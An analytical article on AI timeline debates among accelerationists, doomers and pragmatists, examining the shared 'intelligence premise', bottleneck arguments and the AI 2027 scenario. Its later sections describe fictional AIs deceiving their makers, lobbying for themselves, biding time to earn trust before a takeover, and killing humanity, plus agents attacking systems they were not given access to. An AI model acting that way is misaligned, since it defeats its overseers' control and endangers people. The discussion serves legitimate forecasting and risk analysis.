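# Accelerationist and doomer AI timelines, the premise they are said to share, and the pragmatist alternative

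## The claim that accelerationists and doomers share a premise

"Accelerationist", "doomer" and "pragmatist" are loose names for three camps in the debate over how fast artificial intelligence (AI) will change the world. Accelerationists and doomers both expect very powerful AI soon. Accelerationists expect it to do great good and want companies to develop it quickly, while doomers think it is likely to end in catastrophe, possibly in human extinction. Opponents coined the label "doomer", and many of the people it is applied to dislike it. Pragmatists take AI's capabilities seriously but expect implementation and human institutions to set the pace of its effects.

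The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen is a well-known accelerationist. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), he calls intelligence "the ultimate engine of progress", announces a coming "intelligence takeoff", and argues that any slowing of AI will cause deaths. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has spent decades writing about the dangers of AI, is a clear example of a doomer. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2026) lists his estimate of the risk of human extinction from uncontrolled superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task, as above 95%. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan is a pragmatist. He expects that AI could take over every task that anyone can specify in most cognitive jobs without a sudden break, because people would still do the essential, hard-to-formalise work between those tasks.

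Andreessen and Yudkowsky want opposite things from governments, but hopeful and fearful forecasts often predict the same events at about the same pace. Critics attribute this to both kinds of forecast resting on the intelligence premise, the claim that intelligence is the scarce input to progress and power, and that enough of it removes other obstacles. If the critics are right, one good objection to that premise would weaken both kinds of forecast.

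### The timeline and its three links

The philosopher Dan Williams gives a clean statement of the common sequence. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, breaks it into three links:

1. *Automated AI research.* Within a few years AI does most of the work of building better AI. The resulting loop, known as recursive self-improvement, dramatically speeds up AI progress.
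2. *Superintelligence.* The loop quickly produces systems far more capable than the most capable humans at virtually every cognitive task.
3. *Transformation.* Superintelligence changes the world very shortly after it arrives. Electricity and the internet took decades to change how people live. Here the forecasts run to a century of technological progress in a decade, or to economic growth without historical precedent.

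Each link joins a claim about direction to a claim about speed and scale, and a person can accept the first without the second. They can believe that AI will do more and more of AI research, that the systems will get much smarter, and that they will bring about great change, but that all of this will take far longer than the forecasters expect. Williams leans that way, though he knows of no knockdown argument against the fast timeline and thinks the best sceptical arguments show at most that its proponents have the speed and scale wrong.

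Forecasters of rapid AI progress have a decent record on capabilities. Williams notes that in a 2022 tournament, forecasters with a proven history of accuracy put the chance of an AI system reaching the gold-medal standard in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at only 2.3%. One did in July 2025. This is a single question, and a striking one, so it proves little about the rest of the timeline. But it gives critics reason to be careful about arguments that depend on listing things AI will be unable to do.

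The step about automated AI research is a claim about capability, meaning what AI systems can do in a test. It does not require the intelligence premise, because someone could accept it while thinking that intelligence matters rather little in the world at large.

Superintelligence requires the intelligence premise to hold within one industry. AI research consumes chips, electricity and the running time of experiments as well as ideas. If those run short, even a million artificial researchers will spend much of their time waiting. Amadori and colleagues summarise the reply from forecasters of a fast takeoff, who say that AI may relieve the shortage itself, for instance by speeding up the design and production of better chips. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that yields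 AI more competent than any human expert, while Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the AI 2027 scenario, gives it more than 50%. The two men did not consider that gap very large.

Forecasts of rapid transformation depend on the broadest form of the premise. A superintelligence running on a server has not yet changed anything in a hospital, a chip factory or a planning office. A forecaster who expects it to transform such places within a few years must assume that intelligence can either do slow real-world work quickly or find a way around it.

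Both sides of this debate accept that there are bottlenecks, steps that limit the speed of a whole process however fast the other steps become. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 joint statement, Kokotajlo and two of his co-authors agreed with Narayanan and the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor that automating one part of AI research would leave another part as the bottleneck. They also agreed that this description would no longer fit once "strong AGI" was at work, meaning AI that can learn, adapt and do virtually everything people do, only faster and cheaper. They disagreed about how strong AGI could come about. The AI 2027 side expects AI research to accelerate dramatically when machines fully automate it. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that some obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI lie outside its technical design, so improving the design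 cannot overcome them. They think strong AGI has to learn from the real world as it goes, which limits the pace. Their objection therefore applies to superintelligence as well as to transformation.

### Godlike agents, inevitability and bottlenecks

Critics group accelerationists and doomers together for at least three reasons, which they often conflate. They say that both camps treat AI as a godlike agent. They also call both camps technological determinists, who believe that technology develops on its own course and pulls society along. Finally, they say that both think intelligence removes bottlenecks.

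The political scientist Henry Farrell argues that both camps imagine AI as a godlike agent. His essay *The Singularity is Nigh!*, first published in *The Economist* in 2023, describes them as two sects of one religion, both descended from a 1993 essay by the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. In his account, Ray Kurzweil took the promise of immortality from Vinge, while Yudkowsky took the fear of judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) makes a similar point in drier terms, observing that utopian and dystopian visions both treat AI as something like a separate species.

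Farrell's claim that accelerationists and doomers share a faith has some merit as a description of their tone, but it explains little about their timelines. By Farrell's own account, Vinge and Kurzweil held the same belief but expected different dates. In 1993 Vinge expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years, while Kurzweil expected the Singularity in 2045, more than twenty years later.

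Determinism isn't unique to accelerationists and doomers either. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three manifesto-style texts: one from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of extinction; Andreessen's manifesto; and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which concentrates on present harms to marginalised people. The paper examines how each text pictures the future and the social order, what role it gives to science, and how much room it leaves for human choice. It finds that all three present the future as more or less settled unless people adopt the group's own remedy, which is respectively a global "off switch", free markets and grassroots organising.

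The comparison is useful here because it includes DAIR, which predicts neither superintelligence nor a date for its arrival. A group can therefore meet this standard of determinism without forecasting dates. The standard is also rather loose, since it counts the Machine Intelligence Research Institute as determinist even though the institute calls for an international halt because it thinks a halt could still change the outcome. The comparison also uses only one text for each camp, which is a small sample.

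Still, the two charges are easy to make together. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) does so in its subheading, which accuses technology's "prophets" of selling a godlike superintelligence as inevitable. Even if the prophets are right on both counts, a reader can't tell from this whether the world will change in three years or in sixty.

Only the bottleneck charge determines a timeline, because the charges about godhood and inevitability don't concern how long things take. Suppose a project takes ten years, two spent thinking and eight spent waiting for experiments, construction and permits. AI that thinks a thousand times faster would cut the two years of thinking to less than a day, but the project would still take eight years. A forecaster who believes that superior intelligence also shortens the waiting could predict eight months, or eight weeks. The date therefore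 depends on how much intelligence can shorten the waiting.

### From "thinkism" to a two-by-two chart

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, gave the bottleneck charge a name in *Thinkism*, a late 2008 post on his blog, The Technium. He was writing about a scenario then in circulation, in which a smarter-than-human AI absorbs the internet's spare computing power within hours and works out how to design artificial proteins a few hours later. It emails orders to laboratories, receives the proteins by courier in two days, and assembles them into a device that builds more advanced nanotechnology.

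Kelly saw nothing in physics or the human mind to rule out a machine as smart as a person, and he thought it very possible that one would emerge by 2045. He imagined it arriving on 12 February 2045, Kurzweil's 97th birthday, and predicted that "not much" would happen the next day.

Kelly argued that the scenario confuses intelligence with work. Thinkism is the belief that thought alone can solve problems. But nobody can find out how a cell ages by reading everything written about cells, because the necessary data do not exist until somebody runs the experiments. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, and a clever experimenter cannot speed up a cell's metabolism. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulating a cell does not avoid the delay, since someone has to check the simulation against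 a real cell. Kelly granted that AI would speed science up, perhaps significantly, but denied that the results would be instant.

*Think Twice*, a reply published in January 2013, distinguishes two questions that Kelly had treated as one: how much evidence a mind needs to reach a conclusion, and whether anyone can gather evidence faster than people now do.

On the need for evidence, the essay lists things people could have worked out long before they did. Craftsmen were shaping lenses 2,700 years ago, but nobody used one to see a cell for more than two thousand years. The Antikythera mechanism, a Greek astronomical calculator with about thirty bronze gears, had no equal for 1,400 years. Minds can also sometimes infer a lot from very little information. In one study, half the respondents recognised Napoleon in a portrait six pixels by seven, or about 168 bits. A superintelligence might likewise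 learn from ten experiments what a lesser mind learns from a thousand.

An AI could gather evidence more efficiently by running experiments faster, using tiny quantities of material, running many experiments at once, and choosing better ones. *Think Twice* describes a machine that already performed 1,536 chemical experiments at a time, using 23 nanolitres of each compound, and invites the reader to picture warehouses full of such machines.

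Only part of this argument is convincing. The history of lenses does suggest that ingenuity was in short supply, but the essay concedes that ancient Greece may have lacked a society large and stable enough to make complex gears, which is an institution. The essay also cites the Second World War, which produced radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers within six years. *Think Twice* credits money, more scientists, harder work and the company of other brilliant people. An AI that copied itself a million times could supply several of those, but it would still have to obtain the money and materials.

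The warehouses help when research is limited by the number of experiments, but not when it is limited by how long each one takes. A lab can run fifteen hundred chemical tests in tiny wells in an afternoon, but none of them will show whether a patient is alive in five years. Choosing better experiments is the stronger suggestion, because it reduces the number of trials that must be run one after another.

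Kelly's case also has a gap. He was arguing against a transformation in days, but the forecasts Williams describes cover years. An experiment that lasts a day can be run about 3,650 times in succession in a decade, so Kelly's point about slow cells works well against the scenario of the courier and his proteins but poorly against the forecast of a century of progress in ten years. The two sides are closer than they sound. Kelly accepts that AI will accelerate discovery, and *Think Twice* accepts that somebody must test models against physical reality. They still differ on how many slow steps must happen one after another and how slow each one is.

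Newer versions of the charge come from people who have encountered the slow steps in their own work. In *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence*, the programmer George Hotz, writing as geohot (2026), says he believed in a sudden takeoff until he tried to make things in the real world. Comma, the company he founded, ships a device about as complex as a mobile phone, and he finds the work very hard. Suppliers send the wrong part, chips warp in the oven, a factory takes three months to make a chip, and the boat from China takes three weeks no matter who is on board. He expects machines to succeed humanity in the long run, but he does not expect them to do it by thinking.

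Kapoor, Narayanan and Rishi Bommasani turned the charge into a map of the whole debate in November 2026, when they announced a non-profit research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, set out four theses:

- Advanced AI is a transformative general-purpose technology that could bring broad benefits to society.
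- The speed of human and organisational change will limit the pace of transformation more than progress in capabilities will.
- Institutions are a source of stability in a turbulent period, and they need serious reform if they are to keep serving their purpose.
- Managing AI's risks takes a broad portfolio of defences, of which alignment (getting AI to behave as people intend) is only one. Society's resilience is the most neglected of them and ought to become central.

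The vertical axis of their chart measures how seriously a person takes AI's potential to transform society, and the horizontal axis measures how seriously the person takes the bottlenecks between AI's capabilities and their effects.

| | Takes bottlenecks lightly | Takes bottlenecks seriously |
|---|---|---|
| **Takes AI's potential seriously** | Superintelligence sweeps the bottlenecks away and transforms society by itself | AI is transformative, and institutions shape how and when (the authors' own position) |
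| **Takes AI's potential lightly** | Not described; by the logic of the axes, indifference to both | Existing professions, organisations and rules are fixed points, and technology must fit them |

Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. People in the top left predict that superintelligence will rapidly cure nearly all diseases. People in the bottom right answer that clinical trials take years, and tend not to go further. Kapoor and colleagues also want to ask how trials could go faster, for instance by testing drugs in simulation or by rethinking the regulator. So a pragmatist need not think that bottlenecks are permanent, but does claim that somebody has to widen them and that more capable AI does not do it automatically.

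The authors then place, with some surprise, several of the industry's strongest critics in the top left beside the chief executives, because these critics treat slowing AI's improvement as the main way to keep society safe. This is weak evidence, since a person who sees a one in ten chance that superintelligence would overcome every obstacle could have good reason to want to slow it down without believing that it probably will. The chart's label for the top left, "technological determinism", is also unhelpful, because the view the authors describe there is the one about bottlenecks.

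### The argument, with a strong and a weak premise

Put as carefully as its critics' various statements allow, the argument against both forecasts goes like this:

1. Accelerationists and doomers both forecast that superintelligence will transform the world within a few years of its arrival.
2. Superintelligence could do that only if enough intelligence quickly removed the other obstacles to progress and power.
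3. Enough intelligence will not quickly remove them, because experiments, construction, institutions, permission and human habits move slowly however much intelligence is on hand.
4. Therefore both forecasts are too fast.

The conclusion is about speed. It does not make superintelligence any safer, and a catastrophe that takes forty years is still a catastrophe.

Sharing a premise does not count against either camp. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* observes that rival camps in Silicon Valley can disagree only because they agree on so much, for instance that AI is among the technologies that matter most for the future. The essay compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look remarkably alike to a medieval peasant. Both American parties believe in elections, and that is no argument against elections. Critics of the shared premise have to show that it is false.

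But which premise? People on both sides slide between two.

The *strong premise* is that enough intelligence would make a shortage of anything else stop mattering. The *weak premise* is that intelligence is the scarcest input, so more of it would currently speed up progress more than extra money, materials or time would. The fast timeline follows easily from the strong premise, but no timeline follows from the weak one, because another input could become the limit as intelligence increases. A restaurant that is short of cooks will serve more dinners if it hires some, but if it hires fifty, the number of dinners will depend on its ovens.

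Some people do hold the strong premise. In *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck*, Teslo (2026) recalls an AI laboratory employee asking her over dinner, with evident pity, why she bothered with clinical-trial policy. He said AI would soon be so persuasive that regulatory obstacles would not matter. Teslo adds that she does not think he represents most of the San Francisco technology scene. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI 2027 team's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, published by the AI Futures Project, comes close to the same position. The team expects self-improvement to eventually produce models so capable that any calculation of what AI cannot possibly do becomes "moot".

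Others whom critics place in the same corner do not hold the stronger premise. Andreessen's manifesto names intelligence and energy as its two cornerstone resources and describes them as ideas and the power to make them real, which is the weak premise or close to it. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, predicted a century of progress compressed into a few years, and Kapoor and colleagues quote this as typical of the top left. But Amodei also wrote that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust", which *Quote of the day by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) presents as a reminder that physical bottlenecks limit even superintelligent AI.

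Critics and forecasters can therefore both conflate the two premises. A critic can refute the strong premise and wrongly conclude that this refutes people who asserted only the weak one. The weak premise is quite plausible, but a forecaster can defend it and then present a timeline that only the strong one supports. To justify a fast timeline without the strong premise, a forecaster has to estimate how quickly better AI would overcome each remaining obstacle. This is a reasonable approach, but it makes the disagreement about those obstacles rather than about intelligence in general.

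The intelligence premise covers both progress and power, which face different obstacles, and this difference favours the doomers. The pragmatist's case relies heavily on the need for permission and on professional habit, but these slow down only those who respect them. A new medicine has to wait for a regulator's approval, whereas a superintelligence trying to seize control would not seek approval. It would still face bottlenecks, because it would need electricity, machinery, and people or robots to do things for it. Even so, an objection that rules out rapid cures may not rule out a rapid takeover.

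### Yglesias's objection

The journalist Matthew Yglesias thinks that most of the doomers' opponents are not accelerationists, although the argument so far has assumed that they are. In *What the AI debate is really about*, Yglesias (2024) grants that there may be a handful of true accelerationists, who look forward to silicon minds displacing humanity, but he thinks the great majority of the anti-doom camp are sceptics about superintelligence. Some think AI is a bubble. Others are cheerful about AI as they were about mobile phones, and they argue over competition policy, media bias and start-up profits as they would for any other product. Yglesias calls them normalizers. He finds the label "doomer" just as misleading, since few of the people who raise safety concerns believe that humanity is doomed.

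His accelerationist is more extreme than the one defined here, which is anyone who expects great good from powerful AI and wants it quickly. Even so, the taxonomy that Amadori and colleagues drew up two years later supports him to a surprising extent. They sort expert opinion into three doctrines. The extinction doctrine expects humanity to lose control of superintelligence. The dominance doctrine expects whoever builds it first to gain overwhelming military superiority. The replacement doctrine expects AI to take over much human work without overturning the economic and political order. Only the extinction and dominance doctrines largely agree on the pace and extent of AI development. The people closest to doomers on timelines are therefore strategists who want to build superintelligence first, perhaps because they fear their rivals. The taxonomy places Andreessen's views on jobs under replacement,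 among the sceptics. In his manifesto he talks of takeoff, but he also insists that its adherents are not utopians and that change happens only at the margin.

Any forecast that goes from superintelligence to a transformed world in a few years still has to explain what happens to the obstacles, whoever wrote it and whether or not they welcome the outcome. But fewer people make such forecasts than the claim of a shared premise suggests. An investor who fights AI regulation because they see AI as just another useful product does not hold the intelligence premise, and their position does not depend on it. On the pace of change, that investor is closer to Narayanan than to Yudkowsky. A critic therefore cannot infer the premise from a person's position on regulation, and has to look for it in forecasts that give specific dates and mechanisms.

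## AI 2027, a forecast of catastrophe

AI 2027 is a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published with four co-authors in April 2025. Few forecasts include as many dates and mechanisms. The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, month by month through 2027, then year by year until an AI kills nearly everyone in 2030.

The team did not claim that events would follow this schedule exactly. Co-author Eli Lifland explains in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when the writing began. By publication, the team still considered 2027 the single most likely year for human-level AI, but their medians were somewhat later.

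### From Agent-1 to Agent-5

The plot depends on one number, the AI R&D progress multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would in 1.5 weeks without AI. The multiplier accounts for time spent waiting for experiments, but not for the other half of AI progress, which comes from using more computing power, or "compute".

In early 2026 OpenBrain's model, Agent-1, gives a multiplier of 1.5. Agent-2 raises the multiplier to 3 in January 2027. Agent-2 is nearly as good as the best human engineers at building and running experiments, but it only matches the 25th percentile of OpenBrain's scientists in "research taste", the ability to choose what to study and which experiments to run. Agent-3 arrives in March and codes better than any human. The multiplier reaches 4 that month, 10 in June and 25 in August. Agent-4, which is better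 at AI research than any human, raises it to 50 in September. Agent-5 follows in November, and by December OpenBrain has superintelligence.

Slow adoption is the first bottleneck. In 2025 AI agents struggle to find many users, and in late 2026 the Pentagon wants OpenBrain's models, but its procurement process is slow. Neither delay matters much, because OpenBrain is its own most important customer. It needs income, and the scenario gives it $35 billion of revenue in 2026 against $40 billion of computing costs, but it does not need hospitals or banks to reorganise themselves around its products. From January 2027 it keeps its best model in-house.

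Compute is a harder obstacle and a recurring one. In March OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, equal to 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times normal speed, but research goes only four times as fast. OpenBrain responds by using its surplus of coders to build training exercises that teach research taste. By June chips are so scarce that the company gives up on starting giant new training runs and keeps training the model it has. In September 300,000 copies of Agent-4 think about fifty times as fast as people, making them equivalent to 15 million researchers. They speed up research only fifty-fold because there aren't enough chips to run their experiments.

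### Fitting 118 years of research into one

Kokotajlo and Lifland's *Takeoff Forecast* (2025), a supplement, explains the reasoning behind the last stretch of the forecast. They estimate how long human researchers would take to get from each milestone to the next with a fixed supply of chips, and then how much AI would speed up that work.

| Milestone | Date in the scenario | Multiplier | Years humans alone would need to reach the next milestone |
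|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | 5 | 4 (with a 15% chance of 0) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | 25 | 19 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 250 | 95 |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | 2,000 | |

AI 2027 defines a superintelligent researcher as an AI that surpasses the company's best human researcher by twice as much as that person surpasses the median researcher there.

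The human-only estimates add up to 118 years, and Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI to do that work in about one year. If people would need Y years for a stage, and the multiplier rises exponentially from a to b as the stage progresses, the stage takes Y × (1/a − 1/b) ÷ ln(b/a) calendar years. This gives 0.3 years for the 19-year stage, where the multiplier goes from 25 to 250, and 0.16 years for the 95-year stage. Both results match the medians of their simulation.

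If the multiplier stayed at 25, those two stages would take about four and a half years instead of less than six months. If it stayed at 5, the whole progression would take nearly 24 years. The source of the multipliers therefore matters a great deal.

The figure of 25 already allows for scarce chips. Researchers who work thirty times as fast have a thirtieth as much compute for each hour of work. Extrapolating from informal polls of AI researchers, Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that this would cut the researchers' hourly progress to about 22% of normal, so thirty times the speed yields about seven times the progress. They multiply by 3 for having thirty times as many workers and by 2.5 for making every worker as good as the best, then lower the result to 26 because copies of one model share blind spots. A second estimate, based on interviews with five current or former employees of AI companies,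 gives 24. A third method gave 417, which they set aside as too high, although they had used much the same method to get the coder's multiplier of 5.

These numbers are shaky, but they require only the weak premise that intelligence is currently the scarcest input. Thirty times as many workers at thirty times the speed provide 900 times as much labour, all of it excellent, yet AI 2027 estimates only a 25-fold speed-up. Its supplement accounts for bottlenecks, so a pragmatist would be wrong to object that the forecast ignores them.

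The calculation includes no extra chips for the company, so the increase in the multiplier from 25 to 250 has to come mainly from choosing better experiments and learning more from each one. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked friends who work or used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster a company would go if all its researchers were as good as its best one rather than its median one. Eight replied, and the median answer was 6.25 times, with research taste alone accounting for a factor of 3.25. A superintelligent researcher is better than the best human by twice the gap between the median and best researchers. Each gap multiplies progress by 3.25, and 3.25 squared is roughly 10, so the multiplier rises from 25 to 250.

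This applies the strong premise to one industry, by assuming that enough judgement makes up for a shortage of chips. Eight people's impressions of their colleagues are weak evidence for it. Those impressions concern the range of human ability, but the forecast depends on what lies above that range, where Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that skill at choosing experiments could improve at least a thousandfold. They call part of their argument for such a high ceiling "highly speculative", and their 80% range for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100.

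AI 2027 has a good answer to a cruder objection, which appeals to Amdahl's law. According to this objection, if AI cannot speed up a task that takes 10% of researchers' time, research can never go more than ten times as fast. This holds only if researchers keep doing the same tasks in the same proportions, and someone who picks experiments twice as well needs half as many of them. In its August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project, the non-profit that Kokotajlo leads, cited preliminary tests in which Anthropic's Opus 5 matched expert humans at research taste on tasks with checkable answers. That is real progress, but far short of a thousandfold improvement.

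### Factories and public consent

In the scenario, Agent-5 is far beyond the best humans in every field by mid-2028. America and China set up special economic zones where governments waive bureaucratic rules and AI plans the work. Agent-5 directs human labourers through their phones and augmented-reality glasses. Factories switch to making robots, much as car plants switched to tanks and aircraft in the Second World War, and the robots then help build better factories. By the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month. AI 2027 estimates that a robot economy cut off from the human one would double in about a year.

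The main reference point in AI 2027 is that a modern car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year. AI 2027 also notes that insects can double their numbers in weeks and bacteria in hours. These comparisons show that physics allows fast replication. But a factory that has made its own weight in cars has not made a second factory, let alone the steel mills, chip plants and mines that supply it. The scenario relies on superintelligent design and management to close that gap. This extends the strong premise to the whole physical economy, with much less arithmetic behind it than the forecast for AI research has.

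AI 2027 comes closest to the pragmatist view in its treatment of medicine. In 2028 new drugs arrive every week, and the FDA reviews them at a speed described as unprecedented "but still excruciatingly slow". By late 2029 most diseases have cures. The scenario does not explain how the trials finished in time, and its plot does not depend on them.

Political obstacles arise earlier, and intelligence has little to do with how OpenBrain gets past them. In July 2027, 60% of Americans disapprove of the company and 25% approve. Its domestic rivals lobby for rules to slow it down. In October a whistleblower gives the *New York Times* a memo warning that Agent-4 is working against its makers. Congress issues subpoenas, and foreign leaders demand a pause. OpenBrain carries on, mainly because DeepCent is only two months behind, using a model that Chinese spies stole in February, and the White House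 fears losing to China more than it fears the voters.

From November, Agent-5 lobbies on its own behalf. AI 2027 says the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist, so it does not assume that a superintelligence can talk anybody into anything. The political steps therefore do not need the strong premise, and barely need the weak one. They do need governments to be frightened of each other. That assumption is plausible, but it is a forecast about politics and could be wrong for political reasons.

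### Two endings, two votes apart

The endings diverge in October 2027, when a committee of executives and officials votes on whether to keep using Agent-4.

In the "race" ending, the oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's interests, and Agent-5 wins the trust of the government and the public. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs negotiate a peace treaty under which a jointly designed system, Consensus-1, replaces them both. People believe it will serve both countries, but it inherits the aims of the AIs that built it. In mid-2030, after covering much of the world with factories, Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors.

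In the "slowdown" ending of AI 2027, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain locks the shared memory through which half a million copies of Agent-4 communicate. Researchers question isolated copies, catch them telling contradictory lies, and shut the model down. OpenBrain spends October training a replacement, Safer-1, which reasons in English that people can read. Safer-1 makes research about 20 times faster, compared with 70 times for Agent-4, so OpenBrain risks losing its lead. In November the President uses emergency powers to close five rival American projects and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%. By January 2028 the company has a successor to Safer-1 that shares its makers' goals.

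On the Effective Altruism Forum, Rodriguez and Cox sum up the two endings as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power. If two committee members change their minds, humans stay in control, though possibly only a few of them. The vote affects the pace much less, since research at twenty times normal speed is still extremely fast. Kokotajlo's team still thinks politics can affect the timetable. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the American and Chinese governments act together to hold superintelligence back, and describes a world in which doing so delays it from 2030 to 2040.

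### The revised dates and the scorecard

The team has moved its own dates a lot, in both directions. Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was already 2030 when the scenario came out, and a May 2025 note in AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* reports that he had lengthened his timelines somewhat after feedback. In December 2025 the project replaced its model with *AI Futures Model* (2025), which puts the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model did, largely because it predicts less help from AI along the way.

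*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the forecasts earlier again. It estimates when there will be an "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would keep even if it had to lay off all its human software engineers. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Coding agents had improved faster than either man expected. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he now thought an automated coder would have to manage tasks that take a person one year, rather than three.

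The August update from the AI Futures Project includes a simple model for forecasting when an automated coder will arrive. Kokotajlo estimates that AI makes software engineers at the leading companies twice as fast, that the gain over normal speed doubles every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speedup. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of spring 2028. Extrapolations from the length of tasks AI can finish and from AI companies' revenue gave similar dates.

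The same update clarifies that the forecasts now assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. This is reasonable for a forecast, but it excludes one of the pragmatists' bottlenecks. A pragmatist could therefore accept every date in the update and still expect the actual dates to be later.

At the end of September, Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, put the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at about 50%. In November, METR, an independent evaluator, reported on how fast AI research is accelerating, and the AI Futures Project issued another update, which *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) presents as one of many reactions to METR's report. Another reaction came from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who warned that AIs could take over within six to twelve months. By 27 November, according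 to Patel, Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027. His dates had moved later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026, returning to the scenario's year. Ege Erdil, who debated him, had a median of 2040 for full automation.

It is reasonable to revise a forecast, but medians that move by years within a few months are weak support for any particular date. The published reasons for the changes also almost all concern coding and AI research, and nobody has learned much since 2025 about how fast a superintelligence could build a robot factory.

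*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the project's own review, finds that quantitative measures moved at about 65% of the predicted pace during 2025. At that rate, the takeoff that the scenario places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion predicted. The team expected a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, but the best model scored 74.5%. The top American company led its rivals by two months at most, rather than the predicted three to nine. By August 2026 the estimated pace had risen to between 70% and 90%.

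For a scenario this detailed, that is a good record. Several of the misses in the August grading, though, concern people and governments. In the scenario, China's leadership nationalises AI research in mid-2026 and pours resources into it, but the team concedes that this does not seem to have happened. The largest error was about how prominent AI would be in the public's mind, although the team suspects they chose a poor survey question to measure this. The AI research multiplier has also lagged, and the team now thinks this is partly because it started lower than they had assumed.

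The missed prediction about China matters more than it may seem, because in the scenario, fear of a close Chinese rival is what lets OpenBrain overcome resistance from voters, Congress and its own safety team. However, Chinese models are about seven months behind the American frontier, close to the six months the scenario gives for mid-2026. The team is assessing its own forecast, and has so far covered only the early chapters, which it always considered the best grounded.

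### Catastrophe without customers

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give no timeline in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that companies grow AI systems through training rather than designing them, so nobody can choose what goals a system will end up with. A superintelligence with strange goals would have uses for the matter and energy that people live on, and could take them. They conclude that if anyone builds one with anything like today's methods and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. They consider this outcome much easier to predict than when or how it will happen.

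An objection to fast timelines does little to weaken this argument. Its conclusion would be the same if superintelligence arrived in 2060 and no hospital or bank had ever bought an AI product. The lack of a predicted date also affects what Yudkowsky and Soares want done. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the book's website, advises against waiting for clearer evidence before stopping AI research, because the evidence may not get much clearer until it is too late.

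The book's argument depends on the strong premise applied to power, which is that enough intelligence beats an opponent who starts out with all the factories, armies and power stations. Doomers often compare this to playing chess against a far better player, whose moves nobody can predict but who will certainly win. But the two sides in chess start with equal pieces, and a decent club player will usually beat a computer that starts without its queen and both rooks.

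The doomers' best answer to the pragmatists is that slow institutions could delay the benefits of AI for decades without delaying a catastrophe at all. Buyers, regulators and users can each hold up a benefit, but an AI seizing power needs none of them. Yudkowsky has remarked that AI might destroy the world before the average person can buy a self-driving car. Such a car has to satisfy legislators, insurers and nervous customers, and Waymo has spent years trying to do that with its driverless taxis.

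AI 2027 illustrates the argument poorly, though the argument is sound within its limits. Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup in December 2027, but it holds back because people could probably still shut it down. It spends the next two and a half years earning trust, entering the military, and getting permission to build. By the time the killing starts, poverty is over and the Dow Jones index has passed one million. Abundance comes before the catastrophe and helps bring it about. If generals and regulators adopted AI more slowly than they do in the scenario, they would delay both this takeover and the cures for disease.

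A pragmatist can add that seizing power also takes materials, access and time. An AI that wiped out humanity in 2027 would lose the people who run the power grid and make its chips, so it would need robots to replace them, and building robots takes mines and factories. It would also have to get into systems whose owners want to keep it out. The longer it prepared, the more chances people would have to notice, as OpenBrain's researchers do with Agent-4 in both endings.

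Access looks like the weakest part of this reply. In Kokotajlo's scenario, Agent-4 needs only one organisation to rely on it heavily, and the AI company itself, OpenBrain, has strong commercial reasons to do so. By October, Agent-4 is running OpenBrain's cybersecurity. AI agents also sometimes target systems they were never given access to. In his testimony, Kokotajlo pointed to the roughly one thousand agents that had recently attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and warned that a company with automated research would have swarms hundreds of times larger.

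The point about materials is much stronger, since breaking into a computer does not produce a robot or a power station. It is most convincing for an AI that intends to outlive its victims. Killing a very large number of people takes far less industry than replacing them, so an AI that miscalculated, or did not care about its own survival, could attack before the factories were built.

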